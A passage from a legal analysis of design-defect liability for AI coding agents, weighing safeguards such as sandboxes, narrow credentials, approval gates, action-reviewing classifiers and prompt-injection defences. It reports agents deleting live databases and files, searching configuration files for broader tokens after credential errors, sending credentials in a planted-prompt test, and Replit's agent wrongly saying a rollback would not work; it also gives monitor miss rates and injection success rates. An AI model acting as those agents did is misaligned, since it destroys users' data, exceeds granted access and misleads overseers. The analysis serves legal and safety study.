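Few safeguards prevent every accident, so the useful version of the formula is marginal. It compares the extra cost of a safeguard with the harm that this safeguard would remove. If a safeguard prevents a share *c* of the expected harm, leaving it out fails the test when

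*B* < *c* × *P* × *L*

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a coding agent makes a destructive error in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and each error costs $40,000, so the expected harm is $0.40 a session. One possible safeguard is a narrow gate that stops the agent only before destructive commands. It catches 70% of the errors and interrupts 1 session in 200, and each interruption takes $0.50 of the user's time. Another is blanket approval, which requires the user to approve all 30 actions in a session at $0.50 each. It catches only 40% of the errors because users stop paying attention.

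| Safeguard | Harm avoided per session | Cost per session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gate | 70% of $0.40 = $0.28 | $0.50 ÷ 200 = $0.0025 | Passes: avoids 112 times what it costs |
| Blanket approval | 40% of $0.40 = $0.16 | 30 × $0.50 = $15 | Fails: costs about 94 times what it avoids |

On these numbers, an agent would be defective if it lacked the narrow gate, but not if it lacked blanket approval. The gate would still be worth having if errors were a hundred times rarer, and would no longer be worth having only if it interrupted users more than about once every two sessions. Whether an agent needs blanket approval depends on what it can reach. Blanket approval would break even at an average error cost of $3.75 million, which is far too high for a small company's booking system but might be realistic for a bank's payment records.

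The table leaves out the cost of building the gate. Suppose that cost is $500,000. Over 10 million sessions, it adds $0.05 per session, and the gate still passes easily. Over 1 million sessions, it adds $0.50 per session, and the gate fails. The same missing safeguard could therefore be a defect in a market leader's agent but not in a start-up's. A court might resist that conclusion, especially if the start-up could have bought or copied an existing gate.

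The marginal form also limits what a plaintiff can demand next. Once the narrow gate is in place, the remaining expected harm is $0.12 a session, so the plaintiff has to justify a second safeguard against that $0.12 rather than the original $0.40.

A maker would prefer to have the agent judged as a whole. If each session saves the user $20 of work against $0.40 of expected harm, the agent is obviously worth having, with or without a gate. Twerski and Henderson call this approach aggregative, because it weighs the total risks of a product category against its total usefulness. They rejected it because they feared that juries would condemn whole categories, and they report that American courts have never imposed liability on that basis. With coding agents, the aggregate comparison would more likely favour the maker, since a very useful product could lack almost any number of cheap safeguards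 and still pass. Instruction 1204 leaves some room for the argument, because under it jurors weigh the benefits of "the design" against its risks. But three of its five factors concern an alternative design, and they make little sense unless the jury compares the agent as sold with the same agent plus a gate.

Courts must also decide whose losses belong in *L*. Ramakrishnan warns that product liability developed to protect consumers, and that courts' attention to what consumers want can influence the risk-utility test. An agent's speed benefits its user, but the damage may fall on other people. PocketOS's customers, which were rental businesses, spent a Saturday without booking records because of a tool they had never chosen. *Barker* supports counting their losses, since the court spoke of designs unsafe to "consumers, users, or bystanders". Cursor's maker could reply that the economic loss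 rule would probably bar those customers from suing, and that a jury should not include in *L* a loss that tort law would refuse to compensate directly. The jury should probably still count the loss, because it is deciding how safe the agent should have been, and the gate would have spared the rental businesses whether or not they could sue.

A defendant takes a risk by showing a jury such a calculation. White's *Risk-Utility Analysis and the Learned Hand Formula* opens with a passage condemning Ford for weighing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits" in the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could make a low-speed collision deadly. Ford had put off cheap corrections after a cost-benefit analysis. A maker applying the formula would do the same kind of calculation, yet a jury may punish it for doing so. The risk is lower for an agent maker when the loss is a database, because a price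 on lost bookings is unlikely to shock jurors, but higher if the maker's own spreadsheet shows that the gate was worth building and it shipped the agent without one.

### Which parts of an agent count as its design

The formula compares one design with another, so the parties must agree on what the design includes. Much of an agent clearly counts, because people write the harness, choose which tool calls need approval, set the defaults and decide how far the sandbox extends. A plaintiff can propose an alternative to any of those choices. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt is plausibly part of the design too, and gives the example of one that tells a model to put great weight on pleasing the user.

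He draws the line at the model's weights. In pre-training, the main stage of building a model, an automated process of trial and error adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, so he calls the weights "discovered rather than designed". If a developer writes a faultless system prompt but tests the model too little, and releases it with a hidden tendency that the prompt doesn't address, the natural complaint is that the developer should have tested more. He thinks asking jurors about the cost of "an alternative design" would either confuse them or raise the question of testing indirectly.

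Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* puts more emphasis on the choices people make around that automated search, arguing that humans exert control at every step, from selecting data to training, testing and tuning. That is a fair description of how a coding agent acquires its behaviour. Developers don't set individual weights by hand, but they do decide which tasks to train on and which results to reward. If a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks and never penalizes it for using a credential it happened to find, the resulting behaviour is due in good part to the developer's decisions.

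Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, takes a third position. He agrees that the line between design and manufacturing defects fits AI poorly, but proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would greatly help plaintiffs, because a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however much care it took, and the jury does not weigh risk against utility. The proposal works best when a developer specified one set of data and used another by mistake. It works less well when the developer used the data it meant to and that data turned out to be inadequate, because the flaw is then in the design. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* makes the related criticism that the *Restatement (Third)*'s idea of a defect as a departure from intent suits physical goods better than AI.

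A plaintiff may be able to prove a design defect without analyzing the model's weights. In *Untangling AI Liability*, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can apply the design-defect standard without opening the "black box", because liability depends on outcomes and not on how the AI reached its decision. If an otherwise similar version of a model made half as many destructive errors on the same tasks, the plaintiff could offer it as the alternative design without anyone having to explain which weights made the difference. The comparison would still have to be fair. A model that deletes fewer databases because it refuses half its tasks has a serious disadvantage under the fifth factor.

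In its claim against Cursor's maker, PocketOS could avoid the dispute over the status of trained behaviour. It would only have to argue that a harness around a model known to make mistakes should have had a gate, not that the model should have behaved differently. The dispute matters much more in a claim against Anthropic, which supplied only the model.

### Testing and monitoring

Ramakrishnan's larger objection is that the risk-utility test focuses jurors on the finished product rather than on what the developer did before and after release. In a negligence claim, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, so they can readily consider testing and monitoring. Under instruction 1204, they must instead identify a design to evaluate.

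He gives an example in which software flags suspicious use of a model and employees review the flags. How many reviewers the developer needs and how good the software must be depend on each other, but the design test covers the software and not the employees. If a separate AI model does the monitoring, the claim may depend on whether that model is part of the product the customer bought. The answer depends on technical arrangements unrelated to how careful the developer was.

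A plaintiff can usually plead negligence alongside the design claim. Ramakrishnan doubts that this solves the problem, because the jury hears both claims together and courts discourage jurors from separating them. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that if the design of a Chevrolet Blazer was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it.

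Sharkey had answered an earlier version of this objection from the law professor Bryan Choi. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey 2024) says that product liability does not exclude the human side of development. A plaintiff can support a defect claim by citing the developer's choices, including how it cleaned its training data, tested the model and set the hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. In her later essay, Sharkey quotes a court that required a manufacturer to test its product as part of determining whether the benefits outweigh the risks. She points out that test results are what a court needs to apply the risk-utility test. She adds that a maker's duties continue after the sale, so a developer cannot test a model before release and then ignore the problems users run into.

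Ramakrishnan calls her point about developers' choices "true enough" but thinks the test will still sometimes distort their significance. Who is right depends partly on the burden of proof. If a maker never measured how often its agent destroys data, its ignorance may protect it under section 2(b), because the plaintiff has to establish the risk and there are no test results to obtain. Under *Barker*, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which it will struggle to do if it cannot say what the risks are. California's rule therefore penalizes poor testing, even though the instruction does not mention it.

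The burden shift does not help a plaintiff whose complaint is about human monitoring. If Cursor's maker had employed people to watch for destructive sessions and they had missed this one, PocketOS could not easily call their lapse a design defect, and negligence would be the better claim. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes to connect the design-defect and negligence inquiries by treating an AI system's "safety architecture" as evidence of whether the people behind it met the standard of care. That works for a missing gate, which is visible in the product, but it would not help with an inattentive reviewer, because the architecture contains no evidence of the reviewer's lapse.

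### Why a warning does not replace a safeguard

Agent makers routinely warn users that the agent can make mistakes, that they should review its commands, and that they should keep it away from live systems. A maker might argue that a customer who ignored these warnings is solely responsible for the resulting harm, and older law gave this argument some support. Under a comment to Section 402A, a product carrying a warning was not defective if it was safe to use when the buyer followed the warning.

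The *Restatement (Third)* rejects that approach. If a maker can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so, and a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place is not enough. California courts have taken a similar view of dangers too obvious to need a warning. In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), which the Supreme Court of California relied on in *Barker*, the court held that a jury could find a power mower defective because of an unguarded hole, even one in plain sight.

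People forget warnings, skim them or never see them, while a gate also works when the user is careless. If a warning prevented 10% of the hypothetical agent's destructive errors, expected harm would fall from $0.40 to $0.36 a session. The narrow gate would still remove 70% of that remaining harm, or about $0.25 a session, for a quarter of a cent, so the warning hardly changes the case for the gate. A warning also reaches only the user, and PocketOS's customers could not have acted on a notice in Cursor's documentation.

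A rule in a system prompt is part of the design, but it has much the same weakness as a warning label because the model may not follow it. A maker that relied on such a rule, when it could cheaply have made the harness hold the command for approval, would be in a similar position to one that relied on a label.

Warnings still matter for risks that no reasonable design would remove. On the hypothetical figures, blanket approval costs far more than it saves, so a maker could leave it out and tell users which errors the narrow gate will miss. Claude Code's mode for bypassing permission prompts is a harder case. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, but whether that warning is enough would depend on whether the harness could cheaply detect that it was running outside a sandbox and refuse to start in that mode.

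## Safeguards that could serve as alternative designs, and what they cost

A rule in a prompt can fail even when the model does not disregard it. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analysed historical data on stock options, with instructions to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report by Fadilpašić, gives the fullest account. Claude Code finished ten jobs without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's live files. While clearing out the old copy, Claude Code treated the pointers as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which the job required deleting only about 7,300. The other 48,218 were live work. Afterwards, the project's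 git repository still listed thousands of missing files but no longer had their contents.

All of this comes from one Reddit post, since deleted, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* includes the word "allegedly" in its headline. The failure is believable, though, and a firmer instruction probably wouldn't have prevented it, because the agent was clearing what it had identified as the test copy and was wrong about where the folders led.

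If the harness had let commands change files only inside the test copy, every attempt to delete a live file would have failed, despite the agent's mistake about the folders. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, warns that software enforcing such a limit must work out where a link leads before it checks whether the agent may go there. A limit around the whole project would not have protected the live files if they were inside it.

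### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential that authorizes only certain actions on certain resources and soon expires limits the damage an agent can do if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. A token that could only manage web domains could not have deleted PocketOS's database. Cursor's maker could not have issued such a token, because only Railway controls what Railway tokens can do. An agent maker can, however, keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine receives a limited token for the session, and revoking it does not affect the user's own access.

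Anthropic gives no figure for how much harm this prevents, but it does report a test without such protection. In February 2026 one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed routine set-up steps with a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's built-in defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's files and network connections would have worked. The 25 runs all used one prompt, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

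The main drawbacks of narrow credentials are set-up work and interrupted tasks. Somebody has to decide what access each task needs, and an agent with too little runs into authorization errors. These errors can be dangerous because the agent may respond by looking for other credentials. PocketOS's agent went looking for a token after a credential mismatch, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an agent inside the company that searched configuration files for other tokens after the same kind of error. Narrow credentials therefore offer little protection if the agent can find a broader one in a nearby file.

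### Separating test from production

A separate test environment has its own data and credentials and no route to the live system. It protects against a common agent mistake, treating a shared resource as if it belonged to the test environment. PocketOS and the stock-options developer both had test environments, but a token connected PocketOS's to live data, and 614 pointers connected the developer's. Even Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database.

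Real separation means paying for a second set of servers and storage, and keeping the test data similar enough to the live data for tests to be useful. The stock-options developer would have needed more disk space and copying time to have 614 real folders instead of pointers. Copying customer records into a test system can also create a privacy problem. Most of this work falls to the customer, which makes separation a weak candidate for an alternative design of the agent itself. An agent maker can still choose a cautious default. For example, Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folder that the user selects and Claude's own settings folder.

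### Operating-system sandboxes

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The agent can read files, but it can write only inside its workspace, and it has no network access unless the user allows it. These limits also apply to any program that a command starts. They protect files elsewhere on the computer from changes and make it harder for a hijacked agent to send data out. The sandbox uses features already built into macOS and Linux.

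In Anthropic's internal testing, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company does not describe the sample, and the figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. A plaintiff could still use the figure to answer the objection that a safeguard must interrupt the agent's work.

Sandboxing has other drawbacks. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The first version of Cowork used stronger isolation, running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. Corporate security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on event logs retrieved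 afterwards.

Sandboxes also fail. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported flaws that let a project's settings take effect before the user agreed to trust it. In another case, data left Cowork through a destination that the sandbox had to permit for the product to work. Anthropic fixed both problems and observed that the established isolation tools had worked, while the parts it wrote itself had failed. A plaintiff who proposes "a sandbox" should therefore specify which kind. It also matters whether the sandbox is on by default. *Claude Code sandboxing*, a summary of the launch announcement, describes a sandbox that users start with a command, so it would not have protected a customer who never ran the command.

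### Gates on irreversible actions, and approval fatigue

Anthropic's documentation calls the loss of attention that comes with too many confirmation prompts "approval fatigue." In March 2026, the company reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most prompts concern harmless commands.

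The August post describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command (which could not run). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer guarding a live database might refuse more often. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

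Fatigue explains only part of this result, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. A gate that appears rarely could therefore fail if it shows an unfamiliar command in the usual box. A better gate would state the consequence in plain words, for example that the command will erase a live database and its backups. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people engage with a question they can understand, although they may reject a plan because they want something else. Even if users caught only 13.6% of errors, the narrow gate in the earlier hypothetical calculation would avoid losses worth about 22 times the cost of their time.

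Another drawback of frequent prompts is that users turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the job as a whole instead of each step, which works only if they notice a problem in time.

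Gates are harder to build for computer-use agents. A coding agent's command usually names the operation, but a computer-use agent may request only a click at a point on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) points out that the same click might log in or delete data, depending on what is there. The harness would have to interpret the screen to determine which clicks need approval. The operator of an online service knows what a click on its own page will do, so the service may be better placed to ask for approval.

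### Classifiers that review actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of a human approver. It has been the default reviewer for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. The harness allows read-only actions, such as opening a file, and ordinary edits inside the project without review. It sends everything else, including shell commands, to the second model. The model's fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case.

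The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's text. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness escalates to a person. Anthropic designed the system to block, among other things, the kind of search for stray tokens that preceded the PocketOS deletion.

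| What Anthropic measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (March 2026) | 10,000 tool calls by its own staff | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (March 2026) | 52 real cases, mostly ones where the agent went beyond its request | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed (March 2026) | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands missed (August 2026) | The 1,053 commands shown to the human testers | 11% |
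| Attacks missed after improvements (August 2026) | Synthetic attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% |

The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to a case like PocketOS and also the least precise, because with 52 cases the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. The March results also show the kind of tradeoff a jury would judge under the risk-utility test. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

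The classifier did far better than the human testers, blocking 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

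The classifier costs little to run. It uses a small number of extra tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each tool call, and in August Anthropic stopped charging for them on its individual and team plans. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt new features early may differ from other teams. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But it also found that reviewers catch about one dangerous command in seven, so the advice seems to make sense only if the reviewer is unusually careful.

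A classifier might well have missed the 48,000-file deletion. It does not receive the results of tool calls, so it may have had no evidence that the folders were pointers, and a command to clear out a test copy would have matched the user's request.

### Snapshots and undo

Snapshots and delayed deletion make an agent's mistakes reversible. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it was supposed to be renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a case in March where the snapshots were deleted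 along with the database. The stock-options developer's git history was also within the agent's reach, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

An agent maker can copy a project to a protected place before the agent starts work. It can also restrict deletion, as Cowork does with a folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. That setting does not help if the agent overwrites a file with something worse. But an agent maker cannot add an undo period to another company's service. In the PocketOS case, only Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

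No published figure shows how often undo lets users reverse an agent's mistakes. Its cost is mostly storage, though it also inconveniences customers who want data gone at once, perhaps for privacy reasons. Unlike a gate, it never makes the agent wait. If Crane had been able to reverse the deletion himself on Friday, his customers might have had their bookings on Saturday morning. Undo doesn't help with data the agent has already sent to a stranger or a payment it has already made.

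### Defences against prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, file or message, and an agent mistakes it for an instruction. The usual defence is to train the model to resist such text and to add filters around the model. Results for computer-use agents were poor at the start of 2026. VentureBeat reported figures from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on the model's tests. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

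By July the results were much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, according to the Claude Opus 5 system card, no attack on the model's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. These tests differ from February's, so the figures do not show exactly how much the models improved.

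Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review of the agent's actions and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since updated that review feature. Even with the permission checks off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09%, so most of their resistance seems to have come from training rather than the classifier. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to an attacker who keeps adapting. The success rate against the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% on a single attempt but 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

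CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what hidden instructions can make an agent do, without relying on the model to resist them. If a user asks an agent to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, one model, which receives only the user's request, writes a short program with those steps. A second model reads the notes but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each tool call. An instruction hidden in the notes might spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.

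Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces with 97 user tasks, 70 tools and 27 attacker goals. The designs consistently do well on security, but their usefulness varies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini and found that it stopped every attack but completed only 30% of tasks when nobody was attacking, less than half the undefended agent's rate. AgentSys is a rival defence, and in the same test it completed 64% of tasks and let through 0.78% of attacks.

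Model strength probably explains much of the difference, because CaMeL needs a model that can plan a whole task in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in October on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. The paper also showed that protecting each agent separately can leave the team exposed, because text that one agent treats as untrusted may reach the next as an instruction. An extended version of CaMeL closed that gap and reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. It completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median AgentDojo task, using GPT-4o.

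AgentDojo's tools have clear names and purposes, unlike a computer screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents by having the planning model write out branches in advance for whatever might appear on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic desktop tasks, their design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance and used 1.88 times the tokens. For the 57% figure, a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. A single attempt succeeded 28% of the time on the same 109 tasks. Deceptive content on the screen could still push the agent down the wrong branch of its plan.

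The evidence is weaker still for coding agents. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another access-control system, Progent, to agents that work through a command line, and tested five models on 200 combinations of attack and task for each defence. Neither system clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data. A defence trained into the model did help. The study's conclusion covers only its own adaptations, so a better version of CaMeL might do well. Until someone builds one, a plaintiff injured by a hijacked coding agent would have a stronger case by proposing a more resistant model as the alternative design, together with a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach.

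## Proving in court that a safer design was feasible

A plaintiff who proposes a gate, a sandbox or a more resistant model must support the proposal with evidence. In *General Motors v. Edwards* (1985), a car case that Twerski and Henderson quote, the Supreme Court of Alabama set out what that evidence must show. A safer, practical design must have been available when the maker built the car, and it must have been able to eliminate or reduce the plaintiff's injuries. Its overall utility, taking into account safety, cost and desirability, must also outweigh that of the design the maker used.

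Plaintiffs have lost because they could not show that their proposed design would reduce harm. A federal court in Mississippi dismissed a claim over a stepladder because the plaintiff had no evidence that the proposed design would make accidents rarer or less severe. A federal court in Delaware dismissed a claim against IBM because no evidence showed that a different keyboard would prevent or lessen carpal tunnel syndrome. An alternative design also fails if it keeps the product from serving its purpose. New York Appellate Digest (2015) reports a decision that a table saw was not defective for lacking an interlock that would have limited its use.

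The alternative design also must not replace one danger with another. Twerski and Henderson discuss a Ford Escort whose driver's seat collapsed in a rear-end crash. A different seat might have saved that driver in a rare high-speed collision but hurt more people in the far more common slower collisions. An approval gate on a coding agent could create a similar problem. If the agent stops halfway through moving records between two databases, some records may end up in neither.

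Scholars disagree about how many states require this proof, and about whether particular states do. Twerski and Henderson count Minnesota among the states that require it, but Steenson (1998) reports in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that under *Kallio v. Ford*, plaintiffs there need not prove a feasible alternative as part of their initial case.

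The date of supply is harder to determine for software than for a car, because a coding agent may change every few weeks after it is first supplied. Louisiana's statute requires the alternative design to have existed when the product left its manufacturer's control, and an agent that runs partly on its maker's servers arguably never leaves that control. PocketOS would want the court to judge the version it was running on 24 April 2026, regardless of when it first subscribed, because a later date would let it cite more existing safeguards.

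### Prototypes and experts

A plaintiff can prove that a safer design was feasible without building it. Under a comment to the *Restatement (Third)*, a qualified expert's testimony is enough if it reasonably supports the conclusion that the maker could have adopted the design at the time of sale. Some claims do not need an expert, according to an opinion in a 2016 Connecticut Supreme Court case (Justia, 2016). *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Midpage) lists a Massachusetts example, *Smith v. Ariens* (1978), which concerned a snowmobile with sharp metal on its handlebar. Jurors can judge that danger themselves, but PocketOS would need an expert because jurors can't judge from experience whether a harness could recognize a destructive web request without also blocking hundreds of harmless ones.

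The judge screens the expert first. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), under which the judge considers whether the expert's theory can be and has been tested, how often the method is wrong, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. Some state courts instead apply the older *Frye* standard, under which, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the judge considers only whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

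A plaintiff whose expert is excluded usually loses the case. Twerski and Henderson describe a case in which a combine harvester pulled in a farm worker. The plaintiff's expert proposed an "awareness barrier" at the front of the machine, but the court found the opinion unreliable under *Daubert*, and the maker won without a trial. Even a plaintiff who wins a jury verdict may lose it on appeal. In *Smith v. Louisville Ladder* (2001), a federal appeals court applying Texas law reversed a verdict because the plaintiff's expert had never evaluated the risks of his own alternative. In 1998, Wyoming's supreme court upheld the dismissal of a claim over heavy construction equipment after the trial judge refused to consider the expert's conclusions (opinion available on Justia).

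A plaintiff who offers a credible alternative design can get to a jury even when some facts of the accident are unknown. Luis Prieto operated a laser-cutting system and died when a descending steel beam trapped him. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, noted that nobody saw how he entered the gap where he died and that he could have done so in at least three ways. It still revived part of his estate's claim because there was a genuine factual dispute over whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the danger, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Products liability* (2026).

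Software experts can build prototypes more cheaply than mechanical engineers can. Claude Code's harness can run a customer's own check before each tool call, so an expert could write a check in a few days and show that it blocks the command that deleted PocketOS's database. The expert should also run the check on a large sample of ordinary sessions and count the false alarms. Otherwise the maker could raise the objection that succeeded in *Louisville Ladder*.

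### Rival products and optional safeguards

The most convincing proof that a maker could have built a safeguard is that someone else already had. Carlos Osorio, who injured his hand on a Ryobi table saw at a construction site, pointed to SawStop, a technology that detects flesh and brakes the blade. Abnormal Use's *First Circuit Upholds $1.5 Million Verdict Against Table Saw Manufacturer* reports Ryobi's argument that SawStop would nearly double the saw's price and might make it too heavy to carry. SawStop's inventor testified that wet wood could set it off by mistake. The First Circuit still upheld the verdict, in an opinion by Judge Torruella (2011). An alternative with serious drawbacks can therefore persuade a jury, at least when the injury is to a hand. Preventing the loss of a database might not justify doubling a product's price.

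PocketOS could point to the approval settings in Claude Code and Codex, and to Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had described a month before the deletion. But *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) observes that such approval gates respond to technical risk, while the law is concerned with consequences such as irreversible changes to a live system. A rival's general approval prompt proves that the mechanism works, but not that anyone had built a gate able to recognize this deletion.

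When a maker sells a safeguard as an option, that shows the safeguard was feasible but leaves open whether the maker should have made it standard. In Justia's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, a driver who had lost control of a Toyota Tundra pickup argued that the truck should have had electronic stability control as standard. Toyota offered the feature on the 2005 model for an extra $300, according to Whittemore's *Jae Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation*. The jury still found for Toyota.

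In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a case about a school bus sold without an optional reversing alarm, New York's highest court held that a maker may leave the choice of a safety feature to the buyer if the buyer knows the product well and knows the option exists, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risk. A software company that turns off a sandbox would probably meet those conditions, but a beginner who builds an app by describing it to an agent probably would not, and might never have heard of a sandbox that is off by default.

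### Changes the maker announces after an accident

Replit's database deletion shows how quickly a developer can add a safeguard. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's agent in July 2025. Fortune reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

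Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". That same month he announced automatic separation of development and production databases and improvements to rollback, and said the company was working on a planning-only mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code. The speed of the response is good evidence that at least the database separation was feasible earlier. Separate databases would have protected the data even if the agent did not follow Lemkin's freeze instruction.

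In federal court, a jury might never hear about later safety measures, because Rule 407 bars evidence of them when the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The current text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, lets a judge admit the evidence for other purposes, including feasibility if the defendant disputes it. The rule exists so that a maker will not hesitate to improve a product for fear that the improvement will be used as evidence against it.

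The exception is narrow because the defendant controls whether feasibility is in dispute. If Lemkin sued in federal court, Replit could concede that it had been able to separate the databases and argue only that the product was reasonably safe without separation. Lemkin would then not need to prove feasibility, but the jurors would not learn how quickly the company had changed the design. A judge might admit Masad's remark that the deletion should never have been possible, because it describes the accident rather than a repair, while excluding the list of fixes that followed it.

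California has a different rule for strict liability. Its Evidence Code bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence or culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that this bar does not apply to strict-liability claims. The maker had changed the metal in a vehicle's gearbox after an accident. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one plaintiff from using the repair as evidence. A strict-liability plaintiff in a California state court can therefore show the jury what the maker changed. If the defendant moves the case to federal court, Rule 407 will usually apply instead, so the choice of court may determine whether the jury learns of the change.

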